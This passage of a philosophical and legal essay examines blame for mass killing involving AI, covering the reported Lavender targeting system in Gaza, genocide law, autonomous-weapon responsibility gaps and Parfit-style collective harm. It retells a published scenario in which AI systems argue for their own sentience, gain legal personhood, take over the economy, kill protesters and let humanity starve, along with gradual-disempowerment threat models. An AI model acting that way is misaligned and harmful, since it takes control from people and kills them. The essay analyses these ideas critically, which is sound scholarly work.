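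Other software alerted the army when a marked man came home, and the army usually bombed the house at night, with his family inside. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. For a senior commander, it sometimes allowed more than 100. B. said that on days when too few people had high enough ratings, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

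In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army calls Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, and denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It says analysts must check every target independently, and commanders assess the expected civilian deaths for each strike and do not attack if those deaths would be excessive. The army also denies that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says Hamas uses civilians as human shields.

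The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require a careful check that officers under pressure don't make. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the army acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

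Outsiders can't settle the rest. Fortune (2024) said that the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the army gives access to its systems. It adds that the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

Later reporting has supported the claims about permitted deaths better than the claims about the software. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* found that the army had raised the number of civilians officers could endanger in each strike and dropped a daily limit on the total. The Times checked the orders with officers who knew their contents. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the war, more than in the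 next eight months combined. The army told the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but that it had followed the law. In +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, intelligence officers said that when the army did not know exactly where a commander was hiding underground, it bombed the residential area above him.

In 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported figures from an Israeli intelligence database of militants. By May of that year, the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of the people listed. The reporters compared this with the total number of dead and concluded that 83% were civilians. That share is probably somewhat too high, because it counts fighters missing from the database as civilians. The army said the figures were incorrect.

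### The charge of genocide

In September 2025, a commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council found that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Navi Pillay, one of the three judges who had convicted Akayesu, chaired it. The commission concluded that Israel had committed four of the Convention's five acts, all except the transfer of children. It held that special intent was the only reasonable inference from Israeli leaders' statements and their forces' conduct. The commission is not a court, and its findings are not binding. Israel's foreign ministry called the report distorted and false, said that it relied on Hamas, and demanded the commission's abolition. *Debunking the Genocide Allegations* (Orbach, Boxman and colleagues, 2026), by four Israeli authors, also rejects the charge for the period up to June 2025.

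South Africa brought its case against Israel before the International Court of Justice in December 2023, and the Court has not yet decided whether there was a genocide. It has issued three sets of binding interim orders to protect Palestinians in Gaza. According to allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026), South Africa has until November 2027 to respond to Israel's arguments, and Israel's next submission is due in May 2029. In August 2026 South Africa sent a new dossier to the judges who monitor the interim orders. Daily Maverick's *SA boosts ICJ case while analysts blast government’s Israel coal sales ‘hypocrisy’* (2026) reports that South Africa puts the death toll at 73,407 or more and says Israel has not complied with the orders. Amnesty International's *South Africa ICJ Submission Must Spur States to Press Israel* agrees and says the genocide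 is continuing.

Diana Buttu, a lawyer and former Palestinian Authority spokesperson, argues in The New Arab's *What Myanmar genocide ruling at ICJ means for Israel-Gaza case* that Israeli officials' statements make genocidal intent far clearer than in Myanmar's case. Israel says it is fighting to dismantle Hamas and is not targeting Palestinians as a group.

These allegations concern the whole war, including the restrictions on food and medicine, so they don't depend on whether Lavender worked as the officers described. But if an army lets software choose its targets, that affects how a court could prove the army's intent.

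### What an army's settings reveal

When a program rates people as possible targets, a person has to choose how high a rating makes someone a target. That threshold affects the error rate more than one might expect. In an invented region of a million people, 30,000 are fighters. With a strict threshold, the program marks half of the fighters and one in a thousand of everyone else, while with a loose one it marks four-fifths of the fighters and one in a hundred of everyone else.

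| Threshold | Fighters marked | Others marked | Share of marked people who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15,000 | 970 | 6% |
| Loose | 24,000 | 9,700 | 29% |

When the army loosens the threshold, it marks 9,000 more fighters and 8,730 more non-fighters. Even the looser threshold marks only 1% of non-fighters, which sounds accurate, but there are so many non-fighters that 1% is a large number of people. If B. was right that officers lowered the threshold on slow days, they could not have learned from the early check's 90% figure how often they were wrong on those days, and they had good reason to think they were wrong more often than it implied.

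The figure may also have overstated Lavender's accuracy from the start. It measured links to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, so a person with such links was not necessarily a fighter. One source said the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers.

An officer who approves a single target under a 10% error rate takes a one-in-ten risk of bombing the wrong man. If he approves 44 targets, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

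1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99%.

A general who authorises a list of thousands of targets can be practically certain that he will kill some people by mistake, although he doesn't know which ones. We might therefore say that each officer is reckless, while the general has oblique intent.

That would be too quick, because a company that builds motorways for fifty years can also be practically certain that some of its workers will die, and we don't call its directors murderers. Lawyers disagree about whether someone who takes many separate risks should count as knowing that one of them will come about. The directors seem innocent mainly because roads are worth building and the company tries to keep its workers safe. If the company had saved money by going without scaffolding, directors with the same statistical knowledge would seem much more blameworthy. The general's guilt also depends on whether he had a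 good enough reason and took care.

The law of war permits a commander to launch some attacks that he expects to kill civilians. Under the Rome Statute, he commits a war crime if he launches an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. A written limit of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant would make it hard for him to claim that he had not expected civilians to die. A prosecutor could also compare his limit with those of other armies. +972 Magazine cites Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, who said that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. He also said that the limit was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander.

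Proving purpose is harder, because an army can accept deaths up to a limit without wanting them. Most of the reasons the officers gave suggest indifference. They said that the army bombed men at home because it was easier to find them there, and used unguided bombs on junior militants because guided ones were expensive. The army would presumably have bombed a marked man even if he had been alone in the house. But one officer thought the policy on casualties was so permissive that it "had an element of revenge". If revenge was one reason for a strike, civilian deaths may have been part of its aim. A prosecutor would want to know whether officers ever passed up an equally easy chance to kill a militant away from his family.

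Even an army that deliberately kills civilians doesn't necessarily have special intent, and software makes intent harder to judge because it can single out a group when nobody meant it to. An army might train a program on known rebels, most of whom speak a minority language. If the program treats the language as a sign of rebellion, the army could kill thousands of innocent people from the minority and hardly anyone else. A court that saw only the list of the dead might well infer an intent to destroy the minority, even though the generals thought they were killing rebels.

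Their later behaviour would matter greatly. If they heard in the second week that the program was picking out speakers of the language and switched it off, the killings were a terrible mistake. If they kept using it, they knew whom they were killing. A court could then ask why they accepted those errors when they would surely have fixed a program that kept marking their own supporters. Carrying on wouldn't prove that they wanted to destroy the group, but it would make the innocent explanation less reasonable.

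Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, fears that automation lets states deny intent and present mass deaths as the result of computer errors. The danger is real when a court must rule out every other reasonable explanation before it can infer intent. But computers also keep records. A court could use them to find out when an army lowered its threshold for targeting people, who ordered the change and what the error rate was at the time, even though it might never learn why a soldier at a checkpoint shot a particular man. The danger is greatest if the court never sees those records.

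### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) quotes his explanation that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". If a lift that follows fixed rules crushes someone, we can usually blame whoever designed, maintained or misused it. But if the lift taught itself when to close its doors, its designers may not have been able to predict what it would learn, and the building's owner may not be able to find out what it has learned.

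Robert Sparrow applied this idea to weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender. It does so for reasons of its own, such as not wanting to spend resources on guarding them. If a human pilot had done this, he would be a war criminal. Sparrow considered three candidates for the blame:

1. The programmers. They may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. And if it really makes its own choices, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up child does.
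2. The commander. He sent the aircraft out, but he did not order the attack and could not have predicted it. The more autonomous the aircraft is, the less fair it is to treat it as a shell that he fired.
3. The machine. Sparrow thought that we can't hold it responsible because we can't punish it, as it would have to be able to suffer.

He concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting a just war requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to act unpredictably but not enough to be blamed for what they do.

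Sparrow's argument is about machines that attack on their own. Even as the officers described it, Lavender did not do this. Officers approved the targets, pilots dropped the bombs, and senior commanders made the rules. There may have been too little checking, but plenty of people could have done it. Philosophers have replied to Sparrow's argument in several ways.

### Does the person who starts it answer for it?

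A commander who sends out a weapon he knows is unpredictable has accepted the risk of whatever it does. A man who lets a hungry tiger loose in a school playground can't claim to be innocent on the grounds that he didn't know which child it would attack. Likewise, the commander might not have foreseen that the weapon would bomb surrendering soldiers, but he knew it might do something like that.

Calderonio defends a version of this reply with the example of a car factory that runs by itself once somebody presses a start button. If everything goes as planned, it is reasonable to hold that person responsible for the car. But suppose a part is missing, the robots redesign the car without it, and the car then hurts someone. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to blame only the person who pressed the button, who could neither foresee nor control the redesign. He still denies that the robots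 decided anything, since they only ran a program that someone had given them.

Blame seems to depend on who chose to take the risk and what they knew about it, not on who pressed the button. If a colonel orders a private to launch the aircraft, and only the colonel has read the test results, we should mostly blame the colonel.

This partly answers Sparrow. It is fair to blame a commander for a risk he knowingly took, even if he could not predict the details. But taking that risk may make him guilty only of recklessness, whereas the aircraft killed the soldiers deliberately. If the aircraft isn't a moral agent, nobody is guilty of the deliberate killing. To that extent, Sparrow was right that there is a gap in responsibility.

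### Command responsibility

Military law already holds commanders responsible for killings they did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew about them, or should have known, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A captain who hears his men planning to shoot prisoners and does nothing to stop them can be guilty even if he never wanted anyone shot.

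It is hard to treat an autonomous aircraft as one of the captain's men, because the rule applies only if his forces committed a crime, and an aircraft that isn't a person can't commit one. He also couldn't punish it afterwards.

A better approach is to ask what the commander did wrong. Devitt (2022) reports a proposal that commanders should keep enough control over autonomous weapons to prevent violations of the law of war. They would have to understand what the weapon can and can't do, and limit where and for how long it operates. They might also need to supervise it more closely in a crowded city than at sea. Commanders who ignored these duties would be at fault for their own conduct, whether or not the machine had committed a crime. This removes most of the legal difficulty, provided that states impose such duties.

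Devitt is more worried about blame falling on the wrong people. She thinks society will want to punish someone, and that the operator at the end of the chain is the easiest to find. He may be a "moral crumple zone", like the part of a car that takes the damage in a crash to protect the people inside. An officer who has 20 seconds for each target, and superiors shouting at him for more targets, can't properly judge whether the program is right. He could still refuse to take part, so he isn't innocent, but the people who gave him 20 seconds are more to blame.

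Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes accidents from civilian deaths that result from an army's rules and routines. Armies tend to call the second kind accidents too, or to blame a few bad soldiers. If a rule allows 15 civilian deaths per strike, thousands of civilians can die even if no soldier is bad, so investigators should start with whoever wrote the rule.

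### Is the gap rare or harmless?

Some philosophers doubt that the responsibility gap is worth worrying about. Daniel Tigard argues that there is no gap, because we have many ways of holding people responsible and can adapt them to new technology. Peter Königs asks why a gap would be bad. When lightning kills someone, nobody is to blame, and we don't think justice has failed.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply more specifically by comparing autonomous weapons to bridges and medicines. Engineers can't make a bridge that will never fall down, so society decides what rate of failure is tolerable. Somebody is at fault if bridges fail more often than that, but perhaps nobody is if a bridge meets the standard and collapses anyway. Similarly, perhaps nobody is at fault when a weapon that rarely hits the wrong person does so, especially if human soldiers would have made that mistake more often.

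This seems right in principle. If an army tests a weapon thoroughly, uses it carefully and still kills a bystander in a way nobody could have foreseen, it is better to say nobody is to blame than to look for a scapegoat. The army can still apologise and compensate the family.

But the people who use a bridge also decide, through their governments, how safe it should be, while the people an army bombs have no say in how many mistakes it may make and get nothing in return for the risk. An army that sets its own limit on mistakes is likely to set it too high. If it decided that one wrong target in ten was acceptable, keeping to that rate would be no defence.

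People also can't escape blame by creating a responsibility gap on purpose. A man who gets drunk to work up the nerve to stab his neighbour is still to blame for the stabbing. Likewise, a minister who buys an unpredictable weapon so that nobody will have to answer for a massacre is responsible for the massacre. So a real gap probably exists only when everyone involved acted carefully and in good faith, which will happen sometimes but probably not in most wars.

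### When automated defences set each other off

Critch and Tsimerman imagine a drone war in which automation has made countries less dependent on trade, and so more willing to threaten each other. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations tighten the "red lines" in their drones' programs. Once the automatic retaliation begins, they find it hard to stop and fear looking weak if they try. The drones keep fighting even as the people behind them die.

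Critch and Tsimerman count the deaths as intentional by analogy with transferred intent. In an English case from the 1570s, John Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She took a bite and passed the rest to their small daughter, who ate it and died. Saunders had not wanted to hurt the child, but the judges held that he had murdered her, because he had meant to murder someone. Critch and Tsimerman say that when a single murder leads to a mass killing as collateral damage, the law treats all the deaths as murder.

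This doctrine can't make all the deaths in the scenario murder, because it requires a guilty intent to start from. A president who programs his drones to shoot down enemy drones intends to destroy machines. In 1874 an English court quashed the conviction of a man who had thrown a stone at some people and broken a window, because an intent to hit people was not an intent to damage property. By the same logic, the president's intent to destroy drones can't count as an intent to kill people.

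The doctrine is more plausible if his red line makes the drones bomb a city in revenge, because he then intends to murder its inhabitants. Suppose the other country's drones automatically respond by bombing a third country, which responds in turn. In 1996 California's Supreme Court held that an intent to kill is not "used up" on one victim, so in theory it could apply to billions of deaths. But a prosecutor would also have to show that the president caused all these deaths, when other leaders freely chose how their own drones would respond. It also seems misleading to say that somebody who murdered the people of one city and recklessly started a world war murdered everyone on Earth. He might be guilty of murder for the other deaths too under the Model Penal Code's rule on extreme indifference, which describes what he did more accurately.

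The leaders' decision not to stop the war may be worse than their decision to set the red lines. In a 1983 English case, the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a squatter who had fallen asleep with a lit cigarette, woken to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. He was guilty because he had started the fire and then done nothing about it. A president who learns that his drones are killing civilians, and leaves them on for fear of looking weak, is in a similar position. If he could stop them, and knows that people are virtually certain to die if he doesn't, a jury could convict him of murder without needing transferred intent. If he has given up the power to stop them, we have to look at what he knew when he gave it up.

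Transferred intent would not supply special intent either. If a militiaman shoots at a Tutsi because he wants to destroy the Tutsi as a group, and kills a Belgian standing nearby, he has murdered the Belgian, but he still does not intend to destroy the Belgians. The doctrine only transfers his intent to kill from one victim to another, and special intent depends on why he chose his victims. Likewise, if a government starts a genocide and its drones set off a war that kills everybody, it has committed genocide against the people it set out to destroy, and other crimes against the rest.

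But a red line could itself contain special intent. A government might program its drones to exterminate the entire population of an enemy country if that country ever attacks. It hopes this will never happen, but a robber who means to shoot the cashier if she reaches for the alarm also hopes she won't, and he still has a conditional intent to kill her. If the attack came and the drones obeyed, the government could hardly deny that it had meant to destroy the nation. The International Court of Justice left room for this when it said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the ban on genocide would be relevant if their use involved an intent directed against a group as such.

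### Killing without anyone's help

The drone war had nobody like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a warning of American missiles, judged it to be mistaken and reported a false alarm. The essay *Populectomy.ai* argues that the need for other people's help has protected humanity more generally. Killing many people has required many willing helpers, who don't want to be killed themselves, so it has made more sense to cooperate with rivals than to eliminate them. The essay predicts that once AI can do the killing, people will have much less reason to let their rivals live, and that a few humans may kill most of the others.

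History supports the first part of this argument only to some extent, because those who planned mass killings have usually found enough people to carry them out. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in the Polish village of Józefów told his men that they were about to shoot the village's Jews, and that the older policemen could be excused. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen out of nearly 500 men accepted the offer at first. More dropped out later, but the battalion still shot about 1,500 people that day.

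Still, refusal and reluctance have had some effect. Nazi leaders turned to gas partly because shooting families at close range was wearing down their men. Soldiers also talk about what they have done, and we know about the alleged use of Lavender because six officers were willing to describe it. B. said of the bombing that "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." A dictator with a fleet of autonomous drones would not have to persuade thousands of men to kill, or keep them quiet afterwards.

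Being able to kill without helpers removes an obstacle to killing most of humanity, but it doesn't give anyone a motive to do it. A man who shared an island with one other person could murder him without help, but most people in his position would not. The argument is more worrying when applied to people who already have a motive. A government that wanted to be rid of a minority, but had held back because its army might mutiny, would have one less reason to hold back.

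Engineers could build drones that reject orders to attack civilians, much as armies teach soldiers to disobey plainly criminal orders. This would help against a commander who loses his temper, but not much against a government that controls the software. Such a government could remove the safeguard from every drone at once, whereas it would have to persuade or threaten human soldiers one at a time.

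Obedient drones would make it easier to establish who was guilty. After the Józefów massacre, courts had to decide what each policeman had known and whether he could have refused. If one man ordered ten million drones to kill a people and they obeyed, there would be no human subordinates to share the blame. He would be a murderer in the ordinary sense, and his orders would be the best evidence of whether he was also guilty of genocide.

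## Everyone dies in an automated economy and nobody intended it

A dictator who gives ten million drones one order is easy to blame. But Critch and Tsimerman also tell a story in which almost everyone dies and it is hard to find anyone to blame, because most people involved only did ordinary things, such as buying a robot or selling a field.

The story, published in 2025, starts with customer service. By 2026 companies leave much of their correspondence to language models, and callers who get through to a human ask for a machine instead. From 2027 humanoid robots do people's laundry, accounts and deliveries. People make friends with them because they listen patiently and keep secrets. By 2029 the public is arguing about whether robots are a slave race, and many robots join in because people have trained or asked them to argue that they are sentient. Some countries give robots legal rights.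 Politicians come close to promising that they will approve whatever their AI advisers recommend. The economy improves, and some countries then let AI systems stand for office.

In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, who pledge their earnings to charity and pay a small dividend to their creators. Soon they do nearly all the work and most of the buying, and humans are a minority of both customers and voters. In one region after another, land earns more under solar panels than under crops. Pollution that poisons people but not machines gets worse. People protest, but they lack the money and votes to change anything. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years of farming ending, most of the remaining people starve.

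Critch and Tsimerman classify this omnicide as unintentional, but under their own rule, an omnicide can be intentional even if the intent was to kill only some people, and the machines do kill the violent protesters. Perhaps the rule doesn't apply, because the others would have starved even if nobody had protested. But if the protesters were about to save the farms, killing them helped to kill everyone else. To keep the case simple, we can assume that the protests are peaceful and the machines ignore them.

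### How an economy could stop feeding people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how something like this could happen without any human or machine planning it. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because economies and governments need human labour to function. About 60% of America's GDP is paid to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and soldiers may refuse to shoot their own relatives. Governments funded by oil can more easily ignore their citizens. If AI did the work, generated the taxes and staffed the army, any government could ignore its people more safely than an oil state can now.

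Competition would push everyone in this direction. A company that kept humans in charge would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept humans in charge would fear falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they then depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

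In the milder version of the future they describe, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. In the worse version, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Suppose a field can produce wheat worth $600 a year or electricity worth $2,000. Normally, if too many owners switched to electricity, wheat would become scarce and its price would rise until farming paid again. But people with no wages or other money to spend can't push up the price of wheat, however hungry they are.

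People have starved in roughly this way before. Two to three million died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that food was not much scarcer than in other years, and that labourers starved because their wages fell far behind the price of rice. Some economists think he underestimated the shortage, but few would deny that people can starve when there is food nearby because they can't afford it.

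In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that in such scenarios all the feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would organise to stop the process. They answer that people might not, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinions.

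Jedlička's objection seems strong as a forecast, since people who have lost their jobs and can't buy food usually protest. But it doesn't excuse the people in the story, who are more to blame if they could have stopped the process and didn't than if nobody could have stopped it.

### The harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer has his own victim, attached to a machine, and turns its switch a thousand times. The victim cannot notice the effect of any one turn, but by the end he is in agony. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines.

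Old method: 1 victim × 1,000 turns = 1,000 turns for each torturer.

New method: 1,000 victims × 1 turn = 1,000 turns for each torturer.

The victims suffer as much as before and each torturer does as much as before, but each torturer can now truthfully say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

Parfit thought the torturers were acting just as wrongly, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. One could also deny that the torturers are harmless. If a thousand turns take someone from mild discomfort to agony, they can't all have added nothing. If, as some people think, a difference in pain that nobody can feel is no difference at all, then some of the turns must make the pain noticeably worse, and each torturer risks making one of those turns.

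Starvation is different, because each death happens to a particular person and small shortages may kill nobody. Suppose that 12,000 landowners each own farms that feed a million people, and that eight billion people are alive. The owners switch to solar panels one after another, while everyone shares whatever food is left. The first 4,000 owners use up the surplus and kill nobody. After that, each switch kills about a million people. If an owner expects everyone to switch but doesn't know his place in the order, his expected share of the deaths is

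8,000 ÷ 12,000 × 1,000,000 ≈ 667,000.

He is hardly a harmless torturer.

The owner might answer that if he refuses, he will go bankrupt and a rival will buy the land and switch anyway. This may well be true, but Parfit had a reply. If two gunmen shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman made a difference, but they killed him together and we blame both. The owner has a better excuse if he would lose his home by refusing, since we expect people to sacrifice only so much when it will probably achieve nothing. That excuse doesn't apply to an investment fund that would merely earn less.

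Parfit's principle needs some limit, because otherwise it would condemn even people who had only asked a chatbot for a refund. Their requests also belong to a set of acts that ended in famine, but they had no reason to expect it. The last few thousand landowners did, because they could see the price of bread.

Many people between the customer and the landowner are harder to judge. An engineer writes software that bids for land without knowing what is growing there. A pension manager sees that the software makes money and doesn't ask how. An official in the agriculture ministry knows that food is running short but has no power over land sales, and the minister who has that power has not read the official's report. A single person with all their knowledge and power might be a murderer, but none of them has enough of both.

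In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". Sometimes somebody is guilty and the only difficulty is that outsiders can't work out who. In other cases, nobody has done or known enough to deserve blame in proportion to the harm. Unlike the responsibility gap with autonomous weapons, the problem can arise without any machine making a choice. But it is easy to exaggerate, since the pension manager could have asked what the software was buying and the minister could have read the report.

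### A policy that most of the board opposed

A company's board has three members, Ana, Boris and Chen. The company owns the last farmland in a valley where 40,000 people live, and the board must decide whether to cover that land with solar panels. Under the board's rules, it should install the panels if the company would otherwise fail and the people in the valley can get food elsewhere. The members vote on each question separately.

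| | Will the company fail otherwise? | Can people get food elsewhere? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both questions pass by two votes to one, so the company must build under its rules, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. Boris was right about the food, and the people in the valley starve.

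The board could have voted directly on whether to build, and the people would have lived. But then it would have accepted both reasons for building and still refused to build, and it could not have explained its decision. Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike, including majority voting, can turn every possible set of consistent individual opinions into consistent group opinions. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that to be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes hold views that most of its members reject. This is part of their case that a company can be a group agent, an organisation that forms its own judgments and acts on them.

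They think we can hold such a group responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand what is at stake, and has enough control over what it does. Our company meets these conditions. It had a choice, it could have sent someone to count the food, and it could have left the fields alone.

List and Pettit's practical reason for blaming the company is that the blame its members deserve may not add up to enough. Ana may have believed a reassuring report, Boris opposed the plan and Chen thought it unnecessary. If we could blame only individuals, people could arrange to do terrible things through companies in which nobody was very guilty.

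Something like this happened after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain could not see them from the bridge, and managers had turned down requests for a warning light. An official inquiry found the company at fault at every level. Prosecutors charged it with manslaughter, but in 1990 the judge told the jury to acquit, because the law required prosecutors to prove the guilt of someone senior enough for that guilt to count as the company's. In 2007 Parliament created the offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends instead on how badly senior managers organised the company's work.

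List and Pettit argue that we can blame a company's members as well as the company, for what each member did in voting, carrying out the decision or setting up the rules. Otherwise, blaming the company could let its members off, because a company can't go to prison and a fine may fall on shareholders who knew nothing about the valley. Their view seems right as far as it goes. Boris thought that 40,000 people would starve. He could have resigned, told the newspapers, or voted "no" on the first question whatever he thought about the accounts. That vote might have been a lie about the balance sheet, but letting those people starve was worse. Following the voting procedure shouldn't excuse him.

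The objection is harder to answer if we add a third question, about whether the plan is legal. Suppose Ana thinks it isn't, while Boris and Chen think it is. Every question still passes by two votes to one, so the company would starve a valley even though all three board members now oppose the plan. Whoever let such a vote take effect without asking whether anyone actually wanted to go ahead would deserve a good deal of the blame. Pettit has a similar example, in which workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device.

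We can also blame a group as an agent only if it has some way of forming judgments. The companies and governments in Critch and Tsimerman's story do, but the world economy doesn't. We can say that the economy starved people, as we can say that a drought did, but we can't blame the economy for it.

### Procedures that leave nobody responsible

Logicians have tried to work out exactly when a way of making decisions leaves nobody responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, begin with a strict definition, on which you are responsible for a bad result only if you could have guaranteed that it would not happen, whatever anyone else did. They apply it to factories on a river where 15 kg of waste will kill the fish:

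1. A has 20 kg of waste and B has 10 kg. Both dump it. Only A is responsible, because the fish would have lived if A had held back, whatever B did.
2. Each has 10 kg. Both dump it. Both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish.
3. Each has 20 kg. They decide at the same time, and both dump it. Neither is responsible, because neither could have been sure of saving the fish.

Suppose now that each factory has 20 kg, but B decides second and knows what A did. If A had held back and B had dumped, B would have been responsible for killing the fish, because B could have saved them. By dumping first, A ensured that nobody would be responsible. Jiang and Naumov call A "second-order" responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. If a third factory with 20 kg decides last, and A dumps first, nobody is second-order responsible either, but A is third-order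 responsible.

They prove that this always ends: if *n* agents each act once, in turn, and something unacceptable happens, somebody is responsible at order *n* or lower. But checking whether a procedure leaves a gap gets harder with each order, because each one adds two more layers to the question of whether some choice would have worked against every choice others could have made.

The strict definition doesn't suit a board, where one vote rarely guarantees anything. According to Jiang and Naumov, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2018) instead ask whether a member failed to do what would have been most effective in preventing the result. Even Boris fell short of that standard, because he answered one question honestly when voting against both would have done more. Braham and van Hees then show that, among procedures of this general kind, only a dictatorship can ensure that somebody is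 always responsible and also avoid "fragmentation", in which different people answer for different parts of a decision and nobody answers for all of it.

This is a poor argument for dictatorship. If Ana had been the dictator, we would have known whom to blame for starving the valley, but the valley would still have starved. A procedure that makes lethal decisions less likely is better than one that makes them easier to trace.

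The results also apply less well to an economy, where landowners act repeatedly, often at the same time, and without knowing what all the others have done. Under the strict definition, a factory that dumped enough waste to kill every fish is not responsible, simply because its neighbour might have done the same, so the definition seems to measure control more than blame. Second-order responsibility is still a useful idea. A parliament that let machines own farmland, without making anyone answerable for how they used it, would have done something wrong even before anyone went hungry.

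### Can there be genocide without intent?

British settlers in Australia brought sheep and cattle, which needed the land where Aboriginal people hunted. Many settlers wanted only to sell wool. In a 1987 essay, the historian Tony Barta argued that genocide happened there and did not depend on anyone intending it. He described a "relationship of genocide" between wool producers and hunter-gatherers, whose ways of using the land could not coexist. Settlers killed many people, but Barta argued that the destruction came mainly from this relationship. Moses (2000) agrees that intention is the central issue in the controversy over genocide in Australia.

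The political scientist Guenter Lewy replied to this kind of argument in *Can There Be Genocide Without the Intent to Commit Genocide?* (2007). He points out that Barta himself thought disease might have caused two thirds of the deaths. Lewy's main example is North America, where he attributes at least three quarters of Native American deaths to epidemics. He accepts that two traders at Fort Pitt gave Delaware visitors blankets from a smallpox hospital in 1763, but says that most settlers neither wanted to infect anyone nor understood how the diseases spread. From 1801 the American government vaccinated some Native Americans. If we judged only by the number of dead, we would put a priest who unknowingly carried smallpox to his converts in the same class as the men who planned the Holocaust.

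Lewy also asks whom we would punish, since nobody can put a social system on trial. He quotes the historian Frank Chalk, who objected to Barta that "it is people who kill". African Arguments' *The ICC vs. Bashir* raises a related worry, that a looser test of intent would classify so many crimes as genocide that the word would no longer single out the worst ones.

The *Journal of Genocide Research*, which had published Lewy's article, printed replies by Barta, David Stannard and Norbert Finzsch in 2008. The title of one reply, *With intent to deny*, applied the question of intent to Lewy himself and in effect accused him of genocide denial. Stannard had long argued that people who died of disease were also victims of genocide, because invasion had created the conditions that killed them. In another article, Finzsch describes a continuum from everyday practices to organised mass murder, and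 says we fail to notice the everyday practices because nobody regards them as crimes.

Lewy is right that the crime of genocide requires intent under the Convention, and that a court can't convict a relationship. But he tends to treat mass death as either planned or a tragic accident, and many cases fall between the two. In 1837 a committee of the House of Commons reported that British settlement was devastating Indigenous peoples. Ministers in London could no longer claim ignorance, yet settlement continued. That makes them different from the priest with smallpox, even if they would have been glad for Aboriginal people to survive somewhere else. Barta describes such cases better than Lewy does, though "genocide" may not be the best word for all of them.

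Much of Barta's argument would also apply to an economy run by AI. Solar panels would replace sheep, and people would again lose their food because someone else had a more profitable use for the land, even if nobody hated them. Lewy's best counterargument would be weaker, because colonists knew nothing about viruses, while anyone who converts the last farms would know that people need food to survive.

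But the automated economy differs from the Australian case in two ways. Settlers thought of Aboriginal people as a separate and inferior race, and some set out to exterminate them, so a court could at least look for special intent. The automated economy starves everyone regardless of race or nation, and some of the people who built it and profited from it die too. Settlers also owned the sheep, while in Critch and Tsimerman's story many of the machines are legal persons who own themselves. Chalk's reply might therefore no longer be true, since the killers might not be people.

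A government could still use the automated economy to commit genocide. Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, notes that the Convention's clause on conditions of life apparently covers withholding food. Like Bennett, she tests for intent by imagining that the effect would not occur. Suppose a government can put its solar panels in a desert or on a minority's fields, at the same cost and with the same output. If it moves them to the fields on learning that nobody would die if they went in the desert, that would be strong evidence that it intends to destroy the minority.

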